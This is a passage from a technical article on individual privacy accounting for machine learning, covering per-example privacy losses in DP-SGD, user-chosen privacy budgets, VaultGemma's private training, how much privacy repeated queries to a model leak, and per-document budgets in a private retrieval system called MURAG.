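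| $\varepsilon$ | Clipping limit | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | tuned | 93.29% | 93.64% |
| 0.5 | tuned | 94.62% | 94.90% |
| 1.0 | tuned | 96.25% | 96.25% |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times too high | 84.47% | 92.25% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times too high | 92.07% | 94.30% |
| 1.0 | twice too high | 94.45% | 95.33% |

With tuned settings, the gain at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ is smaller than the usual variation between runs, about half a percentage point. At $\varepsilon = 1$, extra steps brought so little benefit that Feldman and Zrnic didn't add any. They explain that tuning tends to result in a clipping limit at which the hard images use up their whole budget. The remaining images are mostly ones the model already classifies correctly, so it has little more to learn from them.

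The filter helped much more when the clipping limit was too high. The worst-case privacy loss grows with the square of the limit, so a limit 1.5 times too high cut the permitted number of steps from 112 to about 50 at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Worst-case accounting applied this cut even to images whose gradients were far below the limit, while the filter calculated each image's privacy loss from its actual gradients. Feldman and Zrnic argue that poorly chosen settings are realistic when human analysts choose the questions, or when the data stay on people's devices and nobody can tune the settings in advance.

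### How wide is the spread?

Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured the losses without enforcing any limit on them. Their algorithm runs alongside DP-SGD without changing the training. For each example, it stores a running total and the most recently measured gradient length. At every step, it computes the Rényi divergence that a gradient of this length would cause and adds it to the total. At the end, it converts the total into an $\varepsilon$.

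Exact accounting would require measuring every gradient at every step and computing a separate divergence for each distinct gradient length. Yu and colleagues save time by measuring the gradients only occasionally and rounding each length to the nearest hundredth of the clipping limit, which leaves 100 possible values. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photos in ten classes, rounding cut the time to compute divergences from over seven hours to under three seconds.

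This doesn't include the computation needed to measure the gradients. Each measurement takes a full pass through the training data, and in the main experiments, Yu and colleagues did this three times per epoch (an epoch is the number of steps in which training processes as many examples as the dataset contains). To check the shortcuts, they computed exact losses for 1,000 random examples. The estimates correlated above 0.99 with the exact values, even when they measured the gradients only once every two epochs.

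An estimate can still be too low if a gradient has grown since the last measurement. Yu and colleagues also tried clipping each gradient to its last measured length, which makes the accounting exact. This barely affected accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 74.0% with the extra clipping and 74.1% without it.

The values of $\varepsilon$ varied widely:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.24 | 2.7 |
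| Median | 0.43 | 6.7 |
| Average | 0.69 | 5.9 |
| 90th percentile | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| Worst-case guarantee | 2.4 | 7.8 |

About 35% of the CIFAR-10 images reached the worst-case value, compared with about 3% of the MNIST images. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model learns an easy task quickly, after which most gradients are short. They also trained models to predict gender from the face photos in UTKFace and found values from 0.1 to 4.5.

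Each $\varepsilon$ limits an example's memorisation score to at most $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$, if we ignore the small allowance $\delta$ and treat $\varepsilon$ as a true bound for now. For the median MNIST image, this ceiling falls from 0.91 under worst-case accounting to 0.35 under individual accounting. For the median CIFAR-10 image, it stays above 0.99, and even at the 10th percentile it is 0.93. Individual accounting could therefore replace a weak limit on influence with a useful one for most MNIST images, but for hardly any CIFAR-10 images.

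The spread also depends on the clipping limit. Yu and colleagues trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 with several limits, set relative to the median gradient length at the start of training. Nearly 70% of the examples reached the worst-case privacy loss when the limit was a tenth of the median, compared with about 2% when it was 1.5 times the median. But a higher limit means more noise, and limits near the median gave the best accuracy.

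### Hard examples have higher losses

An example that the model still gets wrong late in training keeps producing large gradients. Yu and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 on every dataset between each example's $\varepsilon$ and the logarithm of its final training loss (the model's error on that example, not its privacy loss).

The pattern also shows up between groups. In CIFAR-10, accuracy was lowest for cats and highest for automobiles, and the average $\varepsilon$ was 44.2% higher for cats than for automobiles. In the gender task on UTKFace, accuracy was lowest for faces labelled Asian and highest for faces labelled Indian, and the average $\varepsilon$ was 35.1% higher for faces labelled Asian.

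Yu and colleagues tested whether these gaps reflect real differences in risk by trying to guess which images were in the training set. Against models trained without DP, they guessed correctly 79.7% of the time for cats and 61.4% for ships, where chance is 50%. Against models trained with DP, their simple attack did no better than chance for any class, so they couldn't tell whether the gap persists with DP.

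A common way to help a group with low accuracy is to give its examples more weight in training, but Yu and colleagues warn that this would widen the gap in privacy. Limits on influence create the same conflict, because a tight limit would most restrict the examples from which a model still has most to learn.

### What a single training run leaves out

The figures from Yu and colleagues depend on the sequence of models produced during training, so they define *output-specific* DP. For an example $d$ and a set $\mathbb{A}$ of possible outcomes, an algorithm satisfies this definition if the usual DP inequality holds between any dataset and the same dataset with $d$ added, for every subset of $\mathbb{A}$. The $\varepsilon$ may depend on both $\mathbb{A}$ and $d$, whereas ordinary DP has a single $\varepsilon$ for all outcomes and examples. For DP-SGD, Yu and colleagues let $\mathbb{A}$ contain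 only the runs that match the observed one at every step except the last.

This weakens the guarantee a great deal. The noise is continuous, so the probability that training produces exactly the same sequence of models is zero, whether or not the example is in the dataset. Both probabilities in the inequality are zero, so it holds for any $\varepsilon$. The computed $\varepsilon$ describes a different procedure, in which every step starts from the model that the observed run had reached, whatever the earlier steps produced. Thudi and colleagues similarly object that the guarantee would hold only if the intermediate models weren't random.

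The method of Yu and colleagues can report a low privacy loss by chance. If an example's total loss is 0.5 on some runs and 1.5 on others, the method reports 0.5 after one of the lower-loss runs, whereas Feldman and Zrnic's theorem would give 1.5. The 0.5 describes that run, but nobody can promise it to a contributor in advance or treat it as a limit on the example's influence over the training procedure.

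The theorem gives a true bound, but without a filter it may not improve on worst-case accounting. Thudi and colleagues point out that, with some tiny probability, Gaussian noise might move the weights at every step to values where an example's gradient reaches the clipping limit. The example's largest possible total privacy loss would then equal the ordinary worst case. A filter avoids this by excluding the example from the rest of any run in which its total gets too high.

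Thudi and colleagues instead average over the runs that training could have taken. Let $\rho_t$ be the example's loss at step $t$, which depends on the model that training has reached. Leaving out a factor between about 0.7 and 1, the step adds

$$\frac{1}{r(\alpha - 1)} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(\alpha_t - 1)\rho_t}\right]$$

to the bound, where the average is over models that training might reach by that step, $r$ is three times the number of steps, and $\alpha_t$ lies between $\alpha$ and $2\alpha$. The exponential gives extra weight to bad runs, but their probability also matters. Suppose the exponent is 0.1 on 99% of runs and 3 on the remaining 1%. The logarithm of the average is then 0.26, which is higher than the plain average of 0.13 but far below the worst case of 3.

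Thudi and colleagues tested this per-instance bound on MNIST and CIFAR-10, mostly with models whose ordinary guarantee was $\varepsilon = 10$. Many examples had much lower privacy losses than the worst case, some more than ten times lower. Most of the improvement came late in training. In the first few steps, the bound was sometimes worse than ordinary accounting, because the higher order $\alpha_t$ inflates early losses. As Yu and colleagues also found, examples that the model classified correctly had lower losses than those it got wrong.

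The title *Gradients Look Alike* refers to the intuition behind these results. Removing an example changes the model little if many others would push it in the same direction, but an outlier has no similar examples to make up for its removal.

Estimating the averages requires several training runs, and Thudi and colleagues used ten. A system can't safely use these figures to decide which examples to drop, for the same reason that Bob's presence in the beekeeper count revealed information about Ann. The figures are better for checking a finished training procedure, for instance to show that it is unlikely to memorise a particular example.

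### Predicting how hard an example is to remove

*Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea that an example's effect should be easy to remove if it barely affected the model. Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model resemble one trained without certain examples, using less computation than retraining from scratch. The simplest method is to keep training on the remaining data until the effect of the removed examples fades.

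Sepahvand and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of extra steps needed to forget one example when a model is trained with noise, under some assumptions about how smoothly its error changes. This limit grows with the logarithm of the example's per-instance loss, so a large difference in loss changes the limit only modestly.

They then ranked training images from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a set of photos of house numbers, by estimated privacy loss and formed five groups of 1,000 images from the ranking. For each group, they measured how long a model took to come within 5% of a retrained model on several tests of forgetting. It took longer for groups with higher estimated privacy loss.

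Ranking examples by their losses also predicted how long unlearning took after ordinary training without added noise, which offers no DP guarantee. Sepahvand and colleagues computed these losses as if training had included a small amount of noise, so the values aren't bounds on anything.

The evidence on memorisation is indirect. The privacy losses correlated strongly with an existing stand-in for memorisation scores, the model's average confidence in the correct label during training. The images with the highest privacy losses also took longer to forget than those ranked highest by this measure. Sepahvand and colleagues' bound for removing many examples at once did not distinguish between groups that took different amounts of time to forget, and they leave a tighter bound as an open problem.

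The main experiments in all three papers used image classifiers, so they don't measure how widely losses vary among the documents that train a language model. The formulas apply to any gradients, but the amount of computation would differ. Measuring every document's gradient once takes a full pass through the training data, which would roughly double the gradient computation for a model that sees most of its text only once. Such a model would also have few chances to learn a document and then produce shorter gradients for it, so the losses could be spread quite differently from those in small image datasets used for 100 epochs or more.

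### Budgets that people choose

The privacy losses described so far depend on what an example contains. *Have it your way* (Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues, 2023) instead lets contributors choose their own privacy budgets before training. Ordinary DP-SGD has to give everyone the protection that the most cautious person wants. The paper's individualised DP-SGD lets the model learn more from people who accept a higher $\varepsilon$.

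Boenisch and colleagues propose two methods. *Sample* puts the data of people with larger budgets into more batches. *Scale* gives these people a higher clipping limit. In their approximate formula, a person's Rényi loss grows with the square of the sampling rate or the clipping limit, so a person with four times the Rényi budget can have twice the sampling rate or twice the clipping limit. The trainer chooses these settings so that everyone's budget runs out at the end of training and nobody has to be dropped partway through.

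In one experiment, Boenisch and colleagues randomly assigned $\varepsilon = 1$ to 34% of the examples, $\varepsilon = 2$ to 43% and $\varepsilon = 3$ to 23%. Ordinary DP-SGD with $\varepsilon = 1$ for everyone reached 52.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Sample reached 57.9% and Scale 58.0%. They also fine-tuned BERT, a fairly small language model, to judge how the meanings of two sentences are related. With budgets of 5, 7.5 and 10, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 76.1% with Sample and 76.5% with Scale. Chosen budgets can therefore work for a language model, although the gain here was small.

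The budgets also affected how well actual attacks worked. Boenisch and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 10$ for half the examples and $\varepsilon = 20$ for the other half, and then tried to work out which examples the models had trained on. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.537 for the examples with $\varepsilon = 10$ and 0.581 for those with $\varepsilon = 20$.

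Individually chosen budgets can be combined with Feldman and Zrnic's filter. On MNIST, Boenisch and colleagues raised the budget from 0.30 to 0.31 for half the images, and accuracy rose from 93.64% to 94.16%. This gain of 0.52 percentage points is surprisingly large for such a small change, since raising everyone's budget from 0.3 to 0.5 in Feldman and Zrnic's own test added only about 1.3 points.

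A person's choice of budget may itself be revealing, for instance if people with a certain illness tend to ask for more protection. Boenisch and colleagues recommend keeping the choices private. They also suggest that a regulator ensure even people who ask for the least privacy get enough.

### When one person's risk depends on everyone's choices

Under Sample, other people's choices of privacy budget can affect someone's risk even though that person's $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ stay the same. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the fixed expected batch size, which keeps the average sampling rate constant. If many people choose small budgets, their sampling rates fall and everyone else's must rise. The trainer then adjusts the noise so that each person's guarantee still holds.

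A DP guarantee such as $\varepsilon = 8$ with $\delta = 10^{-12}$ is valid but covers only part of the risk. Any algorithm satisfies DP for many pairs of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and these pairs form a curve. The guarantee fixes only one point on that curve. Two algorithms can share that point and differ everywhere else, so one can expose people much more than the other.

Kaiser and colleagues calculated the effect for people with this guarantee in a dataset of 50,000 examples. They measured risk by an attacker's *advantage*, the largest possible gap between the rates of correct and false claims that a record was in the training set. The upper limit on the advantage ranged from 0.15 to 0.4, depending on the budgets everyone else chose, and was highest when most other people chose much smaller budgets.

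The largest possible advantage equals the largest change that a person's data can make to the probability of any set of outputs. With the same formal budget, a person's data could therefore change the probability of some outcome by at most 15 percentage points in one group of contributors and by up to 40 in another.

To see whether this happens in practice, Kaiser and colleagues split several datasets into people with small budgets and people with large ones, and varied the proportions. They typically trained 512 models per dataset, each on about half of the data, and compared each example's outputs from models trained on it with those from models that weren't. In nine of ten setups, both groups became easier to identify as the share of people with small budgets grew. They found no significant effect in the tenth, which used the full MNIST dataset.

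Kaiser and colleagues repeated the experiments with Scale as a control, and the effect was about ten times smaller. Scale changes each person's clipping limit but not the sampling rate, so a person's curve doesn't depend on what others choose. They used a very small $\delta$ to make the effect easier to measure, so the experiments show that the effect is real, but it is probably smaller in ordinary use.

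Someone could also cause the effect on purpose. Contributors usually agree to a maximum privacy budget, and the trainer may use less, so a dishonest trainer could give one target the maximum and everyone else very little. A group of contributors could do something similar without the trainer by all asking for strong privacy. Neither attack reveals anything by itself, but both make a later attack on the target easier. An auditor who checks only the target's $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ would not detect either one.

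Kaiser and colleagues tested the dishonest trainer on a dataset of credit card defaults, with 1,000 targets and 256,000 trained models. When the trainer kept each target's budget at $\varepsilon = 32$ and lowered everyone else's from 32 to 4, 62% of the targets became easier to identify. A real group of colluding contributors would control only some of the other budgets. Kaiser and colleagues expect the group's effect to depend on its share of the data, but they didn't test this separately. Very small budgets also make the model less accurate, which could expose the attackers.

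As a remedy, Kaiser and colleagues propose adding a third number, $\bar\Delta$, to each person's guarantee. For each rate of false accusations, there is a lowest rate at which an attacker must miss true members, and these pairs of rates form a curve. $\bar\Delta$ limits how far this curve may be from the one the person would get if everybody had the same budget. With $\bar\Delta = 0.05$, shifting both error rates by 0.05 must be enough to make up the difference. If Sample can't meet the limit, the trainer can switch to Scale, or add public data with budgets that balance the sampling rates. Kaiser and colleagues say that a complete and practical defence remains an open problem.

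Feldman and Zrnic's filter should avoid the problem if every example takes part in every step. With plain Gaussian noise, one budget limits a person's loss at every order $\alpha$, whatever other people choose, but every step has to process the entire dataset.

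## Do queries to a finished model add to an example's loss?

Feldman and Zrnic's theorem covers any sequence of analyses of one dataset, so it can describe a conversation with a deployed model as well as a training run. The terms carry over like this:

| In the theorem | In a deployed model |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Training set |
| Analysis | Query (a prompt, and the computation that answers it) |
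| Output | Answer |
| Analyst who chooses each analysis after seeing earlier outputs | Users who write each prompt after reading earlier answers |
| Leaving a record out of an analysis | Answering with a model trained without that example |

This mapping is an inference, though a safe one for the first four rows, because the theorem doesn't restrict what an analysis may be. The last row is harder to map because training has already mixed the example into the model's weights. A filter can't drop the example as easily as a hospital can leave a patient out of a count, so it would need another model to switch to.

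Whether queries add to an example's loss depends on whether the training was private.

### If training was private

Suppose DP-SGD produced the weights $\theta$ with an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee, and users then ask the model any number of questions. Take any set $E$ of possible conversations, and let $h(\theta)$ be the probability that the conversation falls in $E$ when the model has weights $\theta$. This probability depends on how the model samples its words and how users choose their prompts, but not on the training set. Therefore

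$$\Pr[\text{conversation} \in E \text{ with } i] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim A(S)}[h(\theta)] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim A(S^{-i})}[h(\theta)] + \delta.$$

The inequality holds because $h$ lies between 0 and 1, so its average equals the integral of $\Pr[h(\theta) > u]$ over $u$ from 0 to 1, and the DP guarantee applies to each probability. The inequality doesn't depend on the number of questions. This is the post-processing property applied to a chatbot, and it holds even for someone who downloads the weights.

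The same is true of Rényi losses. If training used the individual filter with a budget $B$, no example's total exceeds $B$, however many queries the model answers. Per-person accounting is therefore complete when training ends, and nobody needs to track queries.

The argument fails if the system reads the training data again. This happens if the provider fine-tunes the model on the same documents or lets it search them. It also happens if a filter compares each answer with the training text and blocks copies. A blocked answer then shows that the text was in the training data.

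The bound covers the conversation as a whole, so it doesn't show which answers an example affected. Within the same bound, an example could change one answer noticeably and leave the rest unchanged, or change many answers slightly.

### The largest model trained this way

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, used DP throughout its initial training. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports $\varepsilon \le 2.0$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. This guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), not to each document or person.

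Sinha and McKenna (2025) announced the model in a post also titled *VaultGemma*. They describe the guarantee as a limit on influence, under which the model's response to any query will be "statistically similar" to that of a model that never trained on the sequence.

The value of $\varepsilon$ doesn't establish this for ordinary answers. Ignoring $\delta$, $\varepsilon = 2$ would let one training sequence raise the chance of a "yes" from 12% to 88%. The bound is more useful for rare outputs, such as a particular long sentence. If a model trained without the sequence has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing that sentence, a model trained with it has a chance of at most about 7.5 in a billion.

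The published training settings support a much stronger conclusion, although neither Google document draws it. The training set contains 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion sequences, and the expected batch size was 517,989. Each sequence therefore entered a batch with probability of about 0.00004. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.614 times the clipping limit. Putting these numbers into the order-2 formula for DP-SGD gives a total Rényi loss of about 0.002 after the 100,000 training steps. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a loss of $\rho$ at order 2 limits the change in the probability of any event to

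$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{e^{\rho} - 1}.$$

That comes to between two and three percentage points for any answer or set of whole conversations. The limit is low because each sequence entered only about four batches on average, and an observer doesn't know which ones. The calculation is rough because the exact number of sequences isn't public, but it suggests that "statistically similar" is a fair description for a single sequence.

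The VaultGemma Team also tested for copying by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even when they counted near-copies. Every Gemma model trained without DP reproduced some text.

### What private training costs

The VaultGemma Team compared the model with Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without DP, and with GPT-2, a slightly larger model from 2019. The scores are percentages:

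| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training is about five years behind ordinary training. They also find that, for a given amount of computation, private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than usual.

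Losing factual knowledge can do harm, because a model that lacks information may output a false claim instead of indicating uncertainty. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that VaultGemma's text was less accurate than that of ordinary Gemma models. They also fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training, and had it write articles on the same topics. For science topics, the share of correct claims rose from 52.1% to 56.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 53.5% with private fine-tuning at $\varepsilon = 8$. For AI topics, it rose from 32.9% to 37.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, but fell slightly to 31.6% with private fine-tuning. Repeating a fact in the training data helped, but it had to recur several times before a privately trained model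 learned it at all.

A looser privacy guarantee may not recover much accuracy. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 1B sorted news stories by topic with 90.1% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, 75.3% with $\varepsilon = 3$ and 77.1% with $\varepsilon = 8$. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 79.5%, 46.2% and 48.3%, respectively.

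Fine-tuning with DP protects only the fine-tuning data. The VaultGemma Team warns that calling such a model "private" can mislead, because it may already have memorised text from its initial training.

No larger successor to VaultGemma seems to have appeared. In the June 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha still used it as proof that DP works at production scale, and focused on fine-tuning models on companies' own data.

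### If training was not private

Most deployed models have no such guarantee. Their weights may depend on an example in any way, so only randomness in how they answer queries can keep the example's privacy loss finite.

Suppose a document moves the chance that a model answers "yes" from 0.50 to 0.60. To keep the calculation simple, treat the models with and without the document as fixed, so that only the sampling of words is random. At order 2, the divergences in the two directions are

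$$\log\left(\frac{0.6^2}{0.5} + \frac{0.4^2}{0.5}\right) = 0.0392 \quad\text{and}\quad \log\left(\frac{0.5^2}{0.6} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.4}\right) = 0.0408.$$

The document's loss is the larger of the two, which is 0.0408 per query and 4.08 after 100 such queries. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the total converts to $\varepsilon = 15.6$. Using the best order, about 3.5, lowers $\varepsilon$ to 11.6.

The accounting is somewhat pessimistic, but repeated queries do leak information about the document. A user who asks 100 times expects 60 "yes" answers with the document and 50 without it, with a standard deviation of about 5. If the user guesses "with" whenever there are more than 55 "yes" answers, they will be right about 84% of the time.

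Many systems use greedy decoding, which always gives the most likely answer. If the document moves the chance of "yes" from 0.49 to 0.51, the answer changes from always "no" to always "yes", and a single query has infinite loss. If the document doesn't change which answer is most likely, the loss is zero. Sampling can also produce infinite losses, because common settings give unlikely words a probability of exactly zero. If a word is just above the cutoff with the document and just below it without, an output of that word has infinite loss.

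A provider can add noise to the answers to keep each loss small, an approach called private prediction. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) explain in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* that this is appealing because users of a commercial model see only its answers, while DP-SGD protects the data even from someone who holds the weights. But private prediction has to protect each answer separately, and each token counts as an answer, so a passage of text contains hundreds of them.

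VaultGemma's $\varepsilon$ of 2 covers every answer it will ever give. By contrast, Zhang calculates that 100 answers with an $\varepsilon$ of 2 each have a total of 199.6, even under the tightest rule that works for all such mechanisms.

*The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020) also found in experiments that protecting each answer was most competitive for tens or hundreds of queries and small training sets, and that private training usually did better otherwise. Theoretical analysis shows a similar pattern. According to *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (2024), the standard methods for protecting each answer need a training set that grows with the square root of the number of queries, so 100 times as many queries require 10 times as much data. A newer kind of system can answer unlimited queries by updating itself from the queries it receives, but it must protect those queries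 as well as the training data.

Anyone who keeps a ledger of queries must also choose which measure of privacy loss to add up. Rényi losses can be summed without any correction, even when the queries and their losses depend on earlier answers. A more precise method tracks the full distribution of the privacy loss, and Google used it for VaultGemma, whose training settings were fixed in advance. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* proves that a filter based on this method can exceed its budget when the losses depend on earlier answers, even if every query satisfies DP with $\delta = 0$. A ledger for adaptive queries would therefore be safer using Rényi totals, though they are less precise.

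### What should each query cost?

In the yes/no example, we assumed we knew how much the document changes the answer. In practice, the provider would have to calculate this for every document and every query.

The individual filter uses the largest loss over all datasets that contain the document. For example, a short biography of an obscure potter is the only text that mentions her in some datasets. A model trained on one of these for long enough will almost always give her birthplace correctly, while a model trained without the biography almost never will. The loss assigned to a question about her birthplace must account for those datasets, even if the real training set contains fifty other biographies of her. The provider also can't safely assign zero loss to a question about chess, because in some dataset one extra document might change the whole course of training.

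Clipping limits such effects in DP-SGD, but ordinary training doesn't limit them. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, note that calculating the worst-case change exactly is computationally intractable in general, and that tight bounds exist only for restricted kinds of models, which don't include neural networks. Without a useful bound, the filter would have to exclude every document from the first query.

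The provider could instead add up per-instance losses, which are calculated only for the real training set. Feldman and Zrnic's theorem allows this as long as the provider never uses the losses to drop examples. But to calculate each loss, the provider would have to compare the deployed model's answer probabilities with those of a model trained without the example. For a training set like VaultGemma's, it would have to retrain about 13 billion models and run every prompt through each one.

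Because training is random, retraining once per example isn't enough to measure influence over the training procedure. Panda and colleagues say measuring their version of influence directly takes hundreds of runs with the example and hundreds without it. They define an example's influence as $\mu$ if detecting its removal is as hard as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are $\mu$ standard deviations apart. The sign of $\mu$ shows the direction of the effect. The total influence over $k$ steps, each with influence $\mu$, is at most $\mu\sqrt{k}$.

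This resembles a DP ledger, but it adds up training steps rather than queries. Panda and colleagues use it to estimate influence from the gradients of a single training run. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method found planted examples that steered the model's opinions. Its scores are estimates, so they can't guarantee that an example's influence is small.

### When answers share hidden randomness

The provider draws the weights once and uses them for every answer. An example's effect on that one model may be much larger than its effect on the average answer across all the models that training could have produced, so the provider can't count on getting smaller losses by treating the weights as random.

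A toy example shows why this matters. Let $x$ be 1 if a document is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. Training draws a secret random bit $r$, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and stores it in the model. The model answers one question with $r$ and another with $r \text{ XOR } x$, which is 1 if $r$ and $x$ differ and 0 if they match.

Each answer alone is a fair coin flip, whether or not the document is in the training set, so the losses calculated separately are both zero. But the two answers differ exactly when the document was in the training set. A user who sees both can therefore tell with certainty whether it was, which makes the true total loss infinite.

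This is consistent with the theorem, which uses each query's loss *given the earlier answers*. Once the user knows $r$, the second answer is certain to be $r$ without the document and the opposite of $r$ with it, so its loss is infinite. To compute this loss for a real model, the provider would need to work out which weights are still plausible after each answer, then compare the predictions of all those models with and without the document.

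Zhu and colleagues address this problem with a different measure, the mutual information between the training set and the answers, which is how much the answers reveal on average about which training set the provider used. For two answers, the total is the information in the first plus whatever the second adds for someone who has already seen the first. In the toy example, if $x$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, each answer alone reveals nothing, but the second adds one bit for someone who has seen the first.

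Zhu and colleagues' system starts with a list of possible training sets and secretly picks one. After each answer, it updates the probability that an ideal observer would assign to each set, and it uses these probabilities to decide how much noise to add to the next answer. They prove that the total information revealed is then at most the sum of the limits for the separate answers, even if users choose their questions to extract as much as possible. The calculation is feasible because the list has only 128 training sets, each with its own model. The result limits average information for training sets drawn from this list, so it isn't a Rényi bound for each example.

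Private training avoids the problem because its guarantee covers the weights and therefore anything users could learn about them. The yes/no example avoided it by fixing both models, which leaves no hidden randomness. But the loss may then reflect an accident of one training run, such as the order of the training examples.

### Limiting influence one prompt at a time

The closest explicit proposal comes from work on copyright. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) compares a deployed model $p$ with a "safe" model trained without access to a copyrighted work $C$. The model $p$ is *$k_x$-near access-free* on a prompt $x$ if, for every protected work $C$,

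$$\Delta\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \mathrm{safe}_C(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le k_x,$$

where $\Delta$ is a measure of divergence. If $\Delta$ is the Rényi divergence of order infinity, measured in bits, no output is more than $2^{k_x}$ times as likely as it would be from the safe model. This is close to a per-instance privacy loss for one prompt, except that it works in only one direction. It limits how much a work can raise an answer's probability but not how much it can lower it.

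One way to meet the condition is to divide the works between two models, so that each work is missing from at least one of them. The system then gives each answer a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities for it. If one model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the other assigns it 0.5, the smaller values are 0.5 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no". These sum to 0.9, so the system gives "yes" a probability of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. No answer is more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as likely from the system as from either model, which makes $k_x$ about 0.15 bits.

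The approach depends on the model choosing its outputs at random, as *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) notes. The definition also covers only one prompt and guarantees nothing over many, as *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) points out. The same paper proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still enable verbatim copying.

If the models are fixed and each answer uses fresh randomness, the limits for successive prompts add up, by the same argument as in Feldman and Zrnic's theorem. After 100 prompts like the one above, the total is 15 bits, which allows a conversation to be about 38,000 times as likely as it would be without the work. This total would also be the same for every work, because $k_x$ has to cover all of them. Separate totals would need a separate safe model for each work, and no published version of near access-freeness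 appears to include such totals.

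## Can a system charge each document only for the answers that use it?

Charging training examples for each answer is hard because nobody can work out how much one example affects one answer without a lot of computation. The problem is easier in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model searches a collection of documents and reads the most relevant ones before it answers. A hospital might use RAG with past patient records, for example. The model isn't trained on these documents, so a document it doesn't read can't affect the answer, and that document's privacy loss for the query can be zero.

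Most queries also need only a few documents. Feldman and Zrnic prove that if each record matters to at most $s$ questions, the error in noisy counts grows with $\sqrt{s}$, however many questions the analyst asks. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the individual filter to retrieval in *Private-RAG*, and believe they were the first to do so. Their system, MURAG, limits what all its answers together can reveal about any one document. The guarantee covers single documents, so a patient with several records gets weaker protection. It also assumes that the model never trained on the collection.

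### How MURAG works

MURAG gives every document a budget of $M \cdot \varepsilon_q$, where $\varepsilon_q$ is the charge for one answer and $M$ is the number of times the system may charge a document. For each query, it does the following:

1. Set aside every document with less than $\varepsilon_q$ left in its budget.
2. Score the other documents for relevance to the query, and keep those that score above a fixed threshold $\tau$.
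3. Pick the $k$ highest-scoring documents from this group.
4. Generate an answer from them with a method that satisfies DP with $\varepsilon_q$ and $\delta = 0$.
5. Deduct $\varepsilon_q$ from the budget of every document that passed the threshold, including those that missed the top $k$.

After $M$ charges, a document has no budget left and the system retires it. By Feldman and Zrnic's theorem at order $\alpha = \infty$, the whole series of answers satisfies DP with $\varepsilon = M \cdot \varepsilon_q$, no matter how many questions users ask and even if they choose each one after reading the earlier answers.

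For step 4, Wu and colleagues adapted DPSparseVoteRAG, an earlier system that protects one answer at a time. It splits the retrieved documents into groups and runs the model once on each group, so that each group produces a vote for the next token. It also runs the model without any documents. If a noisy count shows that enough groups agree with the token from the run without documents, the system uses that token. Otherwise, it draws a token at random, with probability proportional to

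$$e^{\varepsilon' v/2},$$

where $v$ is the number of votes for the token and $\varepsilon'$ is the budget for the draw. The system can make only a fixed number of these draws per answer.

Suppose 50 documents cast one vote each and $\varepsilon' = 1$, one of the settings Wu and colleagues tried. A token with 40 votes has a weight of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The roughly 50,000 other tokens in the vocabulary have weights of about 1 each, so the token with 40 votes is almost always chosen. With only 20 votes, its weight would be about 22,000 and it would be chosen about 30% of the time. A token with a single vote has almost no chance, so the system can pass on what many documents agree on, but almost never a fact that appears in only one.

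Every document above the threshold loses $\varepsilon_q$ regardless of how much it changed the answer, even if the answer contains only tokens that the model would have produced without any documents. This is closer to ProPer, which charges a record the full amount whenever a query uses it, than to Feldman and Zrnic's charges for sums. A charge in MURAG's ledger shows that a document was allowed to influence an answer and bounds how much it could have influenced it.

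### Why the threshold is fixed

A simpler system would skip the threshold and always read the $k$ most relevant documents. Individual accounting would then charge every document for every query, because a document's individual loss is the largest effect it could have in any collection that contains it. A soup recipe is irrelevant to a question about heart surgery, but with $k = 50$ the system might still read it if the collection held only ten documents.

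If the threshold is fixed, the recipe's score falls below it in every possible collection, so the recipe's privacy loss is exactly zero. A document that passes the threshold but misses the top $k$ must still be charged, because it would have made the top $k$ in a smaller collection.

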